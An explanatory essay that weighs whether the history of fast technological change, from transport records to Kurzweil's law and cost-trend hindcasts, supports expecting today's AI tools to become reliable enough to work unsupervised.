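# Does a century of fast technological change justify expecting rapid progress in today's AI tools?

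## The argument from a century of transport

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve quickly often point to the history of transport, in which the world went from horse-drawn carts to a space station in about a hundred years. They argue that it would therefore be odd to expect today's AI tools, the chat assistants and programs that do office work but still make obvious mistakes, to stay as they are. The argument matters in practice because it bears on whether tools that need checking today will soon work unsupervised.

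The favourite example is flight. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, at 6.8 miles per hour. Sixty-six years later astronauts flew almost a quarter of a million miles to the Moon, landed and came home. *Aviation's Astonishing Leap* (2013), from the aviation news service AIN, points out that many people alive for the first flight were still alive for the landing. Max Roser uses the same two dates in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), and lists the International Space Station among things that people a few generations ago could not have imagined. He then turns to AI, which he thinks could change the world more profoundly than any other future innovation. A blog post, *The future seems to be arriving earlier*, also moves from the 66-year gap to AI, but notes that after the Moon landing people predicted there would be a colony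 on Mars by now.

### An argument older than flight

An article in The Spectator of 1 August 1868 claimed that the previous fifty years had done more for the comforts of daily life than all earlier history. The writer made exceptions for philosophy, poetry and sculpture.

Daniel Burnham, the Chicago architect and city planner, extended the thought into the future at a town planning conference in London in 1910. He said that fifty years had brought a mighty change and that the pace had quickened immensely, so the next two generations would "demand and get results that would stagger us". He also described progress as a "geometric ratio", an older name for exponential growth. Burnham had a plan to promote. In a letter to Edward H. Bennett dated 17 October 1910, he described the proceedings and said he expected the meeting to help their *Plan of Chicago*.

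Winston Churchill set out a fuller version in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931). Robert Peel, summoned from Rome to form a government in London, had taken as long to make the journey as the Emperor Vespasian took to reach Britain. Churchill thought the changes since then were so large that no earlier period could serve as a guide, so forecasters could only survey the recent course of development and extend it. He also offered a mechanism, that each invention "acted and reacted on other inventions", and he had no doubt that the next fifty years would bring faster change than the last. Some of the things he foresaw are now ordinary, such as wireless devices that let their owner see and hear into a distant room. He also described engines that would run on the fusion of hydrogen, but nobody had built one by 1981, when his fifty years ended. He was right about the general pace of change, but he could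 not infer from it which machines would arrive.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, turned this way of thinking into a law about exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period, so that it doubles at a regular interval called the doubling time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about Kurzweil, illustrates this with a dollar that doubles every day. On the third day, the doubling account holds $4, while someone who earns a dollar a day has $3. By the eleventh day the amounts are $1,024 and $11, and by the thirty-first they are more than $1 billion and $31. The doubling time is one day for this account and about ten years for savings that earn 7% a year.

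Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology grows this way because each generation of tools helps people to build the next. Success also attracts money, which speeds things up further. He put the doubling time of the overall rate of progress at about a decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. (Plain doubling every ten years gives about 14,800; Kurzweil also holds that the doubling itself speeds up, which raises the total.)

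A small model underlies the law. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = bV. Together these give

dW/dt = abW, so W = W₀e^(abt),

which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2/(ab). If spending on computers also grows exponentially and adds to the rate at which knowledge accumulates, the growth rate itself rises, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

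Exponential growth depends on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in strict proportion to computing power. Suppose instead that it accumulates in proportion to the square root of computing power, because people find the easy ideas first. Then W grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last, even though tools still help to build better tools. So the feedback that Kurzweil describes, and Churchill described before him, is not enough by itself to produce exponential growth. It must also be strong enough, and only data can settle whether it is.

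Computing has an impressive record of long-term exponential growth. Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. This is slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001, so by his own figures the growth continued but stopped accelerating.

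#### When one technology reaches its limit

The obvious objection is that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as food and space run out, until their numbers level off at a ceiling. This pattern is called an S-curve. Kurzweil uses the rabbit example himself and accepts that every particular method of making a technology follows an S-curve. But he claims that a new method takes over when the old one nears its limits, so that successive S-curves form one continuing exponential. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he calls this a "cascade" and adds that the pressure to find a successor grows as the limits become apparent.

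Kurzweil's main example is computing. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relay machines, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

Four handovers in one field are decent evidence about that field, but they do not show that a successor must exist in other fields, or that it will arrive before the old method stalls. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer and Intel board member interviewed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, says that steady growth still depends on new creative ideas, and that complexity grows along with the technology. The cascade is also hard to disprove, because if a technology stops improving for thirty years, a believer can always say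 that the successor is on its way. A law that allows for gaps of any length is of little use to someone deciding what to expect of a tool in the next three years.

#### Are the milestones a fair sample?

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones. Five thousand years separate the horse-drawn cart from the car, and less than a century separates the car from the Moon landing. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the lists leave out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of memorable inventions will cluster near the present, whatever the true rate of invention.

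Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen different sources. This answers the suspicion that he picked milestones to suit himself, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about memory, because all fifteen sources look back from roughly the same moment. The acceleration since 1800 is hard to deny, but milestone charts are a poor way to measure it.

### The argument in five steps

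Put as a chain, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Technology grew exponentially for a century.
2. Exponential growth is a general property of technology.
3. AI tools are a technology.
4. So AI tools will improve fast.
5. So AI tools will soon be reliable enough to be left alone.

Showing exponential growth over the century requires a quantity measured repeatedly, and the flight example has only a start and an end. A straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all pass through the same two points. Distance flown rose from 120 feet in 1903 to a quarter of a million miles in 1969, which is a little over 23 doublings, or one every 2.8 years. At that rate, crews would travel about 2.5 trillion miles by 2035, some 900 times as far as Neptune. No such trip is in prospect, and several transport records have stood for decades. A column in the San Mateo Daily Journal (2025), written for the 122nd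 anniversary of the first flight, describes aviation as one tremendous leap followed by several smaller ones, which fits an S-curve at least as well as an exponential.

Kurzweil has narrowed his wording of the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology". His 2024 book states it for "information technologies like computing", which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower version is easier to defend and still covers AI. But carts, aircraft and rockets are not information technologies, so the century of transport is not evidence for it. The remaining evidence is a trend in the price of computation, and cheaper computation does not by itself mean that AI tools make fewer mistakes.

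No one disputes that AI tools are a technology, but "technology" can mean a whole field or one particular method. Transport advanced from the cart to the space station because people built other machines on different principles, not because the cart itself developed that far. An AI tool in an office today uses a particular method, and according to Kurzweil's law, any particular method will level off. The century of transport may therefore be a reason to expect something better to come along, but not to expect this product, or the method behind it, to get much better.

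Saying that AI tools will improve fast is meaningless without a measure of improvement and a doubling time, and the history of transport provides neither for AI. A measure that doubles every year and one that doubles every fifteen years both grow exponentially, but a business choosing software this year would plan quite differently for each.

**Reliable enough to be left alone.** The earlier steps all concern capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. An AI tool that produces a correct tax return in one attempt out of three has the capability. This step concerns reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds and how limited and predictable its failures are. If two tools each get 998 returns in 1,000 right, but one fails by leaving out pages, which the tax office will notice, and the other by inventing income, the first is more reliable.

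Unattended operation, in which no person checks each action or result before it takes effect, requires even more reliability. For example, the tool might file a tax return and pay the bill before anyone has read the return. How reliable the tool must be depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it.

The flight example is evidence about capability rather than reliability. The Wrights showed that a powered aircraft could stay up for 12 seconds, but not that it would do so every time. Apollo 11 was closely supervised throughout, by a crew on board and a control centre on the ground. Someone could accept every claim about exponential growth and still ask why failures should become rare and mild enough for people to stop supervising the machines.

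### A different argument from AI's own record

Another argument that AI tools will improve fast relies on AI's own record rather than the history of transport, and people often confuse the two. Researchers give successive AI systems the same kind of test, plot the results by date and extend the line to predict future results, a method called extrapolation.

The two arguments can fail separately. A plateau in aircraft speed would not affect a measured trend in AI, and Kurzweil could still be right about technology over centuries if that trend slowed next year. The general argument depends on whether AI resembles the technologies that kept growing, while the specific one depends on what the tests measure and whether the causes of past gains will continue. The specific argument is the better starting point for a forecast of the next few years because it at least includes a rate. Like the general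 argument, though, it has difficulty showing why a rising score is a reason to stop checking.

### Why the argument still deserves weight

The argument from transport is weak as a law but much stronger as a warning against assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. People who expected little change have often been wrong, for a reason that Kurzweil explains well. An exponential looks like a straight line over a short stretch, so people project the recent pace forward and miss the compounding. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and seemed to have appeared suddenly. Critics of the project to read the human genome calculated from the speed of the early equipment that it would take thousands of years, but it took less than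 fifteen. Kurzweil's 2024 book adds that AI mastered Go, essay writing and bar examinations sooner than even experts had expected.

Critics concede the point about intuition. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a forecast its author saw in early 2020 that American COVID-19 cases, then a handful, would reach the hundreds of thousands by the end of March. The author could find no error in the forecast but still could not quite believe it.

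These cases are selective, and a fair count would include the forecasters who expected too much, such as those who promised the Mars colony. But they are enough to show that we can't conclude an AI tool will keep failing at a task just because it fails today. Refusing to plan for better tools is also a forecast, and such forecasts have often been wrong in computing. The cases don't show when tools will improve, or give any reason to expect that the improvement will be in how often they make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

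## How long past technologies kept improving

Speed of travel is the easiest way to test the premise that technology grew exponentially for a century. A horse-drawn coach went at about 10 mph, and a spacecraft in low orbit goes at about 17,500 mph. That is a 1,750-fold increase, or about 10.8 doublings. Over a hundred years, it averages one doubling about every nine years, or nearly 8% growth a year.

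Yuri Gagarin reached orbital speed in April 1961. The cart-to-space story usually ends with the International Space Station, which goes no faster, because anything in a low orbit has to travel at about that speed. All 10.8 doublings had happened by the time Gagarin landed, so ending with the station obscures more than sixty years in which top speed hardly changed. If speed had kept doubling every nine years after 1961, astronauts would now travel at over 2 million mph. The fastest anyone has gone is just under 25,000 mph, half a doubling more than Gagarin.

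People who drew this curve while it was still rising did not foresee that it would stop. In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speeds of walkers, horses, ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. Each vehicle's speed rose sharply and then levelled off, but a new vehicle always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. It bent upwards even on graph paper that shows exponential growth as a straight line. There was some reason to trust the curve, because Air Force officers had used it in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did so that October. Stine extended the curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speeds by 1982.

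In an essay that the critic Simon Reynolds (2012) quotes on his blog, the anthropologist David Graeber tells a similar story about Alvin Toffler, who wrote about accelerating change in 1970. The top speed at which humans could travel had been about 25 mph for most of history, then rose to 100 mph in 1900 and about 25,000 mph in 1969. Toffler had good reason to think this growth was exponential, but top speed had stopped rising in 1969.

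### Records for speed and altitude

The crew of Apollo 10 set the speed record on 26 May 1969, on their way back from the Moon. The closest anyone has come since was in April 2026, when NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon. collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) gives their top speed as 24,664 mph, against 24,791 mph for Apollo 10. (Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* has a slightly higher figure for Apollo 10, 24,816 mph.)

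NASA officials put the crew about 130 mph short of the speed record. The pilot, Victor Glover, reported that the capsule's displays had shown Mach 38.89, nearly 39 times the speed of sound. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* gives this as 29,839 mph, which would be a record by a wide margin, but that figure uses the speed of sound at sea level, about 767 mph. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air where the capsule reached its top speed, so the same Mach number means fewer miles per hour there.

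Artemis II broke the record for distance from Earth, passing the 248,655 miles that Apollo 13 reached in 1970, and was expected to turn back at about 252,756 miles (NASA, 2026). That is 1.6% farther after 56 years, a pace at which doubling the distance would take about 2,400 years. Even this gain may not reflect better technology, because both crews looped around the far side of the Moon, and their maximum distance depended largely on where the Moon was.

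Before that plateau, the record for manned altitude grew rapidly. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, traces this growth in *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022). Balloons and aircraft raised the record from 11 km in 1923 to 22 km in 1935. Nobody broke it again until 1951, probably because engineers were occupied with the Second World War. Rocket aircraft then raised the record, and in 1961 Gagarin reached 327 km. A Gemini crew reached 1,369 km in 1966, Apollo 8 reached 377,349 km in 1968, and Apollo 13 later reached 400,171 km. From Gagarin to Apollo 13, the record doubled about every ten and a half months.

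Aircraft speed records followed a different path, rising faster after 1956 and then stopping in 1976. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that official records rose by an average of 16 mph a year from 1903 until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, beat the old record by a large margin. They then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965. The last record, which still stands after fifty years, is 2,193.2 mph, set by an SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, on 28 July 1976 (Ammous 2017, *Slowdown*). If records had kept rising by 129 mph a year since then, the figure would now be about 8,600 mph.

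Airspeed did not grow exponentially for long, even while it was rising. A gain of 16 mph a year is 16% of a 100 mph record but only 2% of an 800 mph one, so with steady gains of this size, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ammous's milestones show this. Aircraft passed 100 mph in 1912, 200 mph in 1921 and 400 mph in 1931, so those doublings took nine and ten years. The next took more than sixteen, because the first piloted aircraft to break the sound barrier, in October 1947, flew at less than 800 mph.

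Cars whose engines turned their wheels held the land speed record until 1963, and near the end of that period the record was rising by only 1.8 mph a year. Jet-powered cars then took over, and AI Impacts (2019) measured a rise of 164 mph a year, but over a period that ended in 1965. The record barely rose from 1970 to 1997.

In all three cases, growth was steepest shortly before the longest plateau. A forecaster in the late 1960s who extended the trend from only the most recent years would therefore have overestimated later growth more than if they had used any other period.

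### A survey of plateaus

Transport might be an unrepresentative example. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers a wider range, with eleven series of measurements that each track one kind of performance over several decades. The series contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21.

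| Measure | Years covered | Start and length of each plateau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors (average) | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 years (to end of data) |
| Pulling force of locomotives (average) | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 years |
| Efficiency of steam power plants (average) | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years (to end of data) |
| Crewed altitude (record) | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years (to end of data) |
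| Land speed (record) | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years |
| Height of structures (record) | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 years |
| Superconducting temperature (record) | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 years |
| Particle accelerator energy (record) | 1930–2010 | slowed in 1935 for 5 years and in 1960 for 20 years |
| Light intensity (record) | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years |
| Fibre-optic capacity times distance (record) | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 years |
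| Bridge span (record) | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 years |

The total of 18 includes two slowdowns in particle accelerators, which never stopped improving. The altitude plateau has since ended, after 56 years, with Artemis II. The longest run of progress was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which one worked kept rising from 1910 to 1988. None of the eleven technologies improved for a full century without a pause.

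Overall, the series spent about 45% of their years on a plateau, sometimes right after fast growth. The laser raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, doubling it every six months, but the record then stood for 19 years. Most of the plateaus did end. Bridge-building, for example, did not progress steadily after 1937, but it made further progress after 1970.

#### How far to trust the survey

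Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts judged where progress had stopped by looking at the graphs, without statistical analysis, and someone else might draw the boundaries differently. Most of the series came from a larger project, which Katja Grace (2020) summarised. She warns that much of the project's data is somewhat unreliable and that its methods involve many judgments.

The choice of series is a bigger problem. That larger project was a search for sudden leaps in technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, gathered from Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. A series with a sudden jump is likely to be flat before and after it. Heninger was also collecting examples of progress stopping, so his list cannot be used to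 estimate what share of technologies never stop improving.

Eight of the eleven series also track records, which stay flat until somebody breaks them, even if ordinary performance improves the whole time. In an extreme case from Grace, the Egyptians built the tallest pyramid within about a hundred years of their first, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. That long gap doesn't mean that builders learned nothing in between.

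Sood, James and colleagues (2012) chose their technologies differently in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which makes their study a useful check. They tracked the best product on sale for each of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. Performance again rose in steps with flat periods between them, but the flat periods were mostly much shorter. The average wait between steps was 19.7 years for incandescent lamps and 1.25 years for magnetic storage, and it was under eight years for 21 of the 25 technologies. Part of the difference arises because they counted any improvement, however small, as a step. They also found that newer technologies tend to take larger steps with shorter waits between them, which supports the expectation that recent technology will improve faster than old.

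The evidence suggests that technologies commonly stop improving for years at a time, and that 21 years is a poor guide to how long the next stop will last.

#### Why progress stopped

Heninger suggests several reasons why improvement slows or stops, but doesn't test them. Some technologies approach a physical limit. With others, engineers refine a basic design until they have the best version of it, and further improvement requires a new design. The surrounding system can limit the scale of a machine, regulation can hinder development, and changes in cost can remove the incentive to improve (cheap fuel makes it less worthwhile to design an efficient tractor). Governments and companies can also move their researchers to other work.

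War may explain many of the plateaus and slowdowns. Seven of the 18 began between 1935 and 1943, in fields as different as tractors and bridges, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence that technologies slow down or stop improving by themselves. But the war can't fully explain how long they lasted, since the bridge plateau continued until 1982.

### How the endpoints decide the answer

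The same few histories can support either a story of rapid growth or one of stagnation, depending on the dates.

| Measure | Period | Change | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top human speed | a century, coach to orbit | 10 to 17,500 mph | 9 years |
| Top human speed | 1969–2026 | none | no growth |
| Aircraft speed record | 1903–1976 | 6.8 to 2,193 mph | 9 years |
| Aircraft speed record | 1976–2026 | none | no growth |
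| Crewed altitude | 1961–1970 | 327 to 400,171 km | 10.5 months |
| Crewed altitude | 1970–2026 | 400,171 to 406,771 km | 2,400 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 35 to 885 km/h | 12 years |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil traces the speed of intercontinental travel from ocean liners to the Boeing 707 and says it has been essentially constant since. He says the Boeing 787 cruises a few per cent faster than the 707. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* says today's airliners are slightly slower, at 480 to 510 knots compared with 525 for the 707, mainly because flying faster burns more fuel. On either account, a traveller in 1958 who expected speeds to rise over the next sixty years as they had over the previous sixty would have been badly wrong.

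Pessimists can also pick start dates that favor their case. Almost any measure of space travel shows stagnation if it starts in 1969, at the peak of a burst of spending on the Moon race. It is fairer to report the whole series and identify where the rate of progress changed.

A measure of progress that depends on a threshold can stay flat through years of real improvement and then jump. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts calculates that this equalled about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had been improving in speed and range for sixteen years, but none of this showed in the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' machine could already have matched the liners of 1909, at about 30 mph, if it had been able to fly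 far enough. Whether an AI tool is fit to work unsupervised is also a threshold measure, so a tool that fails to qualify year after year may still be getting better, though the failure is not evidence that it is.

Aviation since the 1970s shows the opposite problem, in which one measure stalls while others improve. Ammous argues that the industry went backwards. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, and no airline sold tickets for flights that fast when he wrote. He also accepts that flying has become safer, cheaper and more widespread. Whether aviation has improved therefore depends on which of these measures matters to the person asking. Similarly, an AI tool can become faster and cheaper every year without making fewer mistakes.

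Ammous contrasts aircraft with cars, which he says set new speed records every few years. That seems to conflict with the land speed record, which barely rose between 1970 and 1997, unless he means a narrower class of car.

The rate of improvement also depends on which technology is measured. Smil calculated growth rates for several things that modern life depends on, and most improved by 1.5% to 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and indoor lighting became 2.6% more efficient each year between 1881 and 2014. The fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014. These rates compound, so they fit the premise that technology grows exponentially, but doubling takes 23 to 47 years. A tool that improved at 3% a year would be about 9% better after three years, and its users might not notice.

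### Two centuries of steam engines and horses

A technology's improvement (what the best machine can do) is different from its spread (how many people use it and for how much of their work). People confuse the two when they reply to forecasts of rapid progress by pointing out how slowly new machines replace old ones.

Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter about the history of technology, uses the steam engine to show how long a technology can take to spread. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories, and about a hundred to move ships and trains. An observer in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would one day do all the work of horses, but two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses.

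At first the railways increased the demand for horses. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them from the station to the farm or shop. An agricultural census in 1860 recorded an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses".

The steam engine improved a great deal, though the number of horses in use did not reflect it. Newcomen's engine moved only back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, and it burned so much coal that it was profitable mainly at coal mines. James Watt and others produced smooth rotary motion and cut fuel use with a separate condenser. Later engineers used high-pressure steam to make engines small enough to move themselves along a track.

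Some of the delay came from the machines themselves. Two hundred years of improvement in power and efficiency did not make steam engines light enough for most farms, where their weight damaged the soil. Tractors replaced horses in the fields only after the petrol engine made a lighter tractor possible in the early twentieth century. Electric motors took about fifty years from their invention to transform production, in large part because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around many small motors instead of one large engine.

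A technology can also spread faster than it improves. Far more people fly now than in 1958, but planes fly at about the same speed. Low use of an AI tool in an office is therefore poor evidence that the tool has stopped improving, and we can't infer much from a tool's popularity about whether it is making fewer mistakes. Roots of Progress guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, but this is mainly a forecast about how quickly AI will spread, and it is compatible with either fast or slow improvement in the tools.

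### When progress moves to another technology

These plateaus are consistent with the view that progress shifts from one technology to another. Transport stalled around 1970, but computing advanced rapidly, and the world of 2026 would astonish a visitor from 1970 even though the aircraft would look familiar.

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the main technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, at the end of what he calls "the special century". Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly*, which reports his view, makes an exception for the exponential growth of computing power. Kevin Kelly makes a similar distinction in The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*. He describes a slide by George Whitesides, then head of the space company Virgin Galactic, showing that vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if their top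 speed resumed its past tenfold increases. Kelly bets that this won't happen. He says that most technologies that keep doubling deal in information, while energy technologies, such as transport and batteries, generally do not keep doubling.

The boundary between fast-improving computing and slower technologies is blurry. Kelly puts solar power on the slow side, while Smil lists solar cells among the products that the microchip revolution improved. Progress has also been slow in parts of computing. Kryder's law holds that the density of data on magnetic disks doubles every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months. Of the 25 technologies they studied, only fibre-optic and wireless data transfer grew at around the pace of Moore's law.

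Still, AI is clearly closer to computing than to aviation, and it is reasonable to expect faster progress from it than from corn or steel. But Kurzweil's argument is that a new method will take over the same job when the old one stalls, and the reply weakens this argument if progress can move to a different field instead. The original job may then stop improving, since a faster computer does not get anyone to Sydney sooner.

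It is also easier to see which technologies kept improving than to predict which ones will. Stine's 1961 essay plotted other curves besides speed. He expected anyone born after 2000 to live forever, barring accidents, and thought that by 1981 a single person would command as much energy as the Sun gives out. He also thought that by 1970 a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain. He described all the curves as having the same shape and being about to shoot upwards. Computing kept growing exponentially for decades and the others did not, but to predict that in 1961, Stine would have needed to know something about computers that was not on the graph.

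## How well past trends have predicted the years that followed

Stine's essay contained one curve that kept rising and several that did not, too few to show whether extending a trend is a good way to forecast. A fairer test is a hindcast, in which the forecaster picks a past date, uses only the data available then, and compares the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, and their results are the best statistical case for extrapolation.

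### Two laws of falling costs

The familiar version of Moore's law is about transistors on a chip. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt),

where p₀ is the cost at the start and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. A watt of solar capacity, for example, cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year, so it has halved roughly every seven years.

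Other technologies have become cheaper at very different rates. The figures below follow from Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | Typical deviation from trend in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months | 130% |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months | 27% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 18 months | 46% |
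| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years | 16% |
| PVC plastic | 7% | 10 years | 6% |
| Neoprene rubber | 2% | 35 years | 2% |

Wright's law predicts a product's cost from cumulative production (the number of units ever made) rather than from time. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage. The law is named after an engineer who published a study of aircraft manufacturing in 1936. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) puts the fall for solar modules at 23% per doubling. At that rate, a unit that costs $100 when 1,000 have been made will cost $77 when 2,000 have been made and $59 at 4,000.

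Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. For solar modules, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years and cost fell 23% with each doubling, which is about 11% a year. The forecasts differ when production stops growing at that steady rate. If factories stopped making a product, its cost would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's. Neither law explains why costs fall, and chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

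### How quickly a forecast gets worse

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a constant step down. If y is the logarithm of cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average step, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The usual alternative is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and assume that costs scatter around it, so that after an unusually expensive year the cost should drop back to the line. In a random walk, the next step starts from wherever the cost is now, and the shocks add up.

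A forecaster doesn't know the true drift, so they estimate it from the average of the last m yearly changes. This average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the ups and downs in between cancel out. The choice of dates therefore matters, as it did for aircraft speeds.

A forecast t years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. There will be t new shocks, which contribute tK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong. Its own squared error averages K²/m, and carrying it forward for t years multiplies this by t². Adding the two gives

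expected squared error ≈ K²(t + t²/m).

(K is also an estimate, which multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3) whatever the value of t. With three yearly changes or fewer, the formula breaks down.)

Suppose the forecaster has seven yearly changes, so m = 7. For a forecast two years ahead, the factor in brackets is 2 + 4/7, or about 2.6. For seven years ahead, it is 7 + 49/7, or 14. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this factor, which rises from 1.6 to 3.7. The error is therefore about 2.3 times as large at seven years as at two. At seven years, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true drift. A longer record would reduce that half but not the other half, which comes from future shocks.

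### The results of 6,391 hindcasts

For their main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only six years of data. They started from every possible year in every series and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to precede another like it. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding one number to the model, choosing its value to match the errors they had observed. That makes the test a little less independent, but the single number was enough to make the model match the errors at nearly all 20 distances. With this correction, the factors for m = 7 rise from 2.6 to about 3.7 and from 14 to about 24.

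Forecast errors kept shrinking as the record used grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, the most that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. Extending only the last few years of a trend therefore usually discards useful information. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

The corrected formula shows how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year, as erratically as that of solar modules, and a forecaster has seven yearly changes to go on. Two years ahead, there is about one chance in four that the cost will not have fallen. Seven years ahead, that chance is about one in six, and the central forecast is that the cost will have halved, but the middle two-thirds of possible outcomes range from about a quarter of today's cost to slightly above it. Over the longer period, the forecaster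 can be more confident that the product will get cheaper but less confident about how much, which is a problem for anyone who needs it to reach a particular price by a particular date.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar modules to forecast their cost in 2030. They estimated a chance of about 5% that a module would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. So even with a long record of fairly steady improvement, the top of the range for a forecast 17 years ahead is about sixty times the bottom.

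Fast-improving technologies are even harder to predict. Across the 53 series, the size of the yearly shocks rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, though they suggest that investors may be trading risk against return. A forecaster should expect a much larger error for a technology improving by 40% a year than for one improving by 4%.

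These margins are wide, but expert forecasts can be worse. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside extrapolation, and they see the main advantage of their method as being that the size of its errors is known.

Knowing how much of a product people will make adds little to a forecast of its cost. Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for 51 of the technologies, comparing the two laws. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, but it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so good and bad years barely disturb it, and in most industries it rises fairly smoothly over time. The result doesn't show that production is unimportant. If making more of something causes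 its cost to fall, a government could speed up progress by buying more, but Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link is not established. Cheaper products also sell better, which would produce the same correlation.

### The technologies that reached the sample

These results seem at odds with the plateaus in transport, where extending the trend would have given very inaccurate forecasts. Short records may partly explain the difference. Many series have only 15 or 20 points, and the average period of progress in AI Impacts' survey lasted 20 years, so a typical series could end before a plateau began. Some trends in the data did break, and the measured errors include those breaks.

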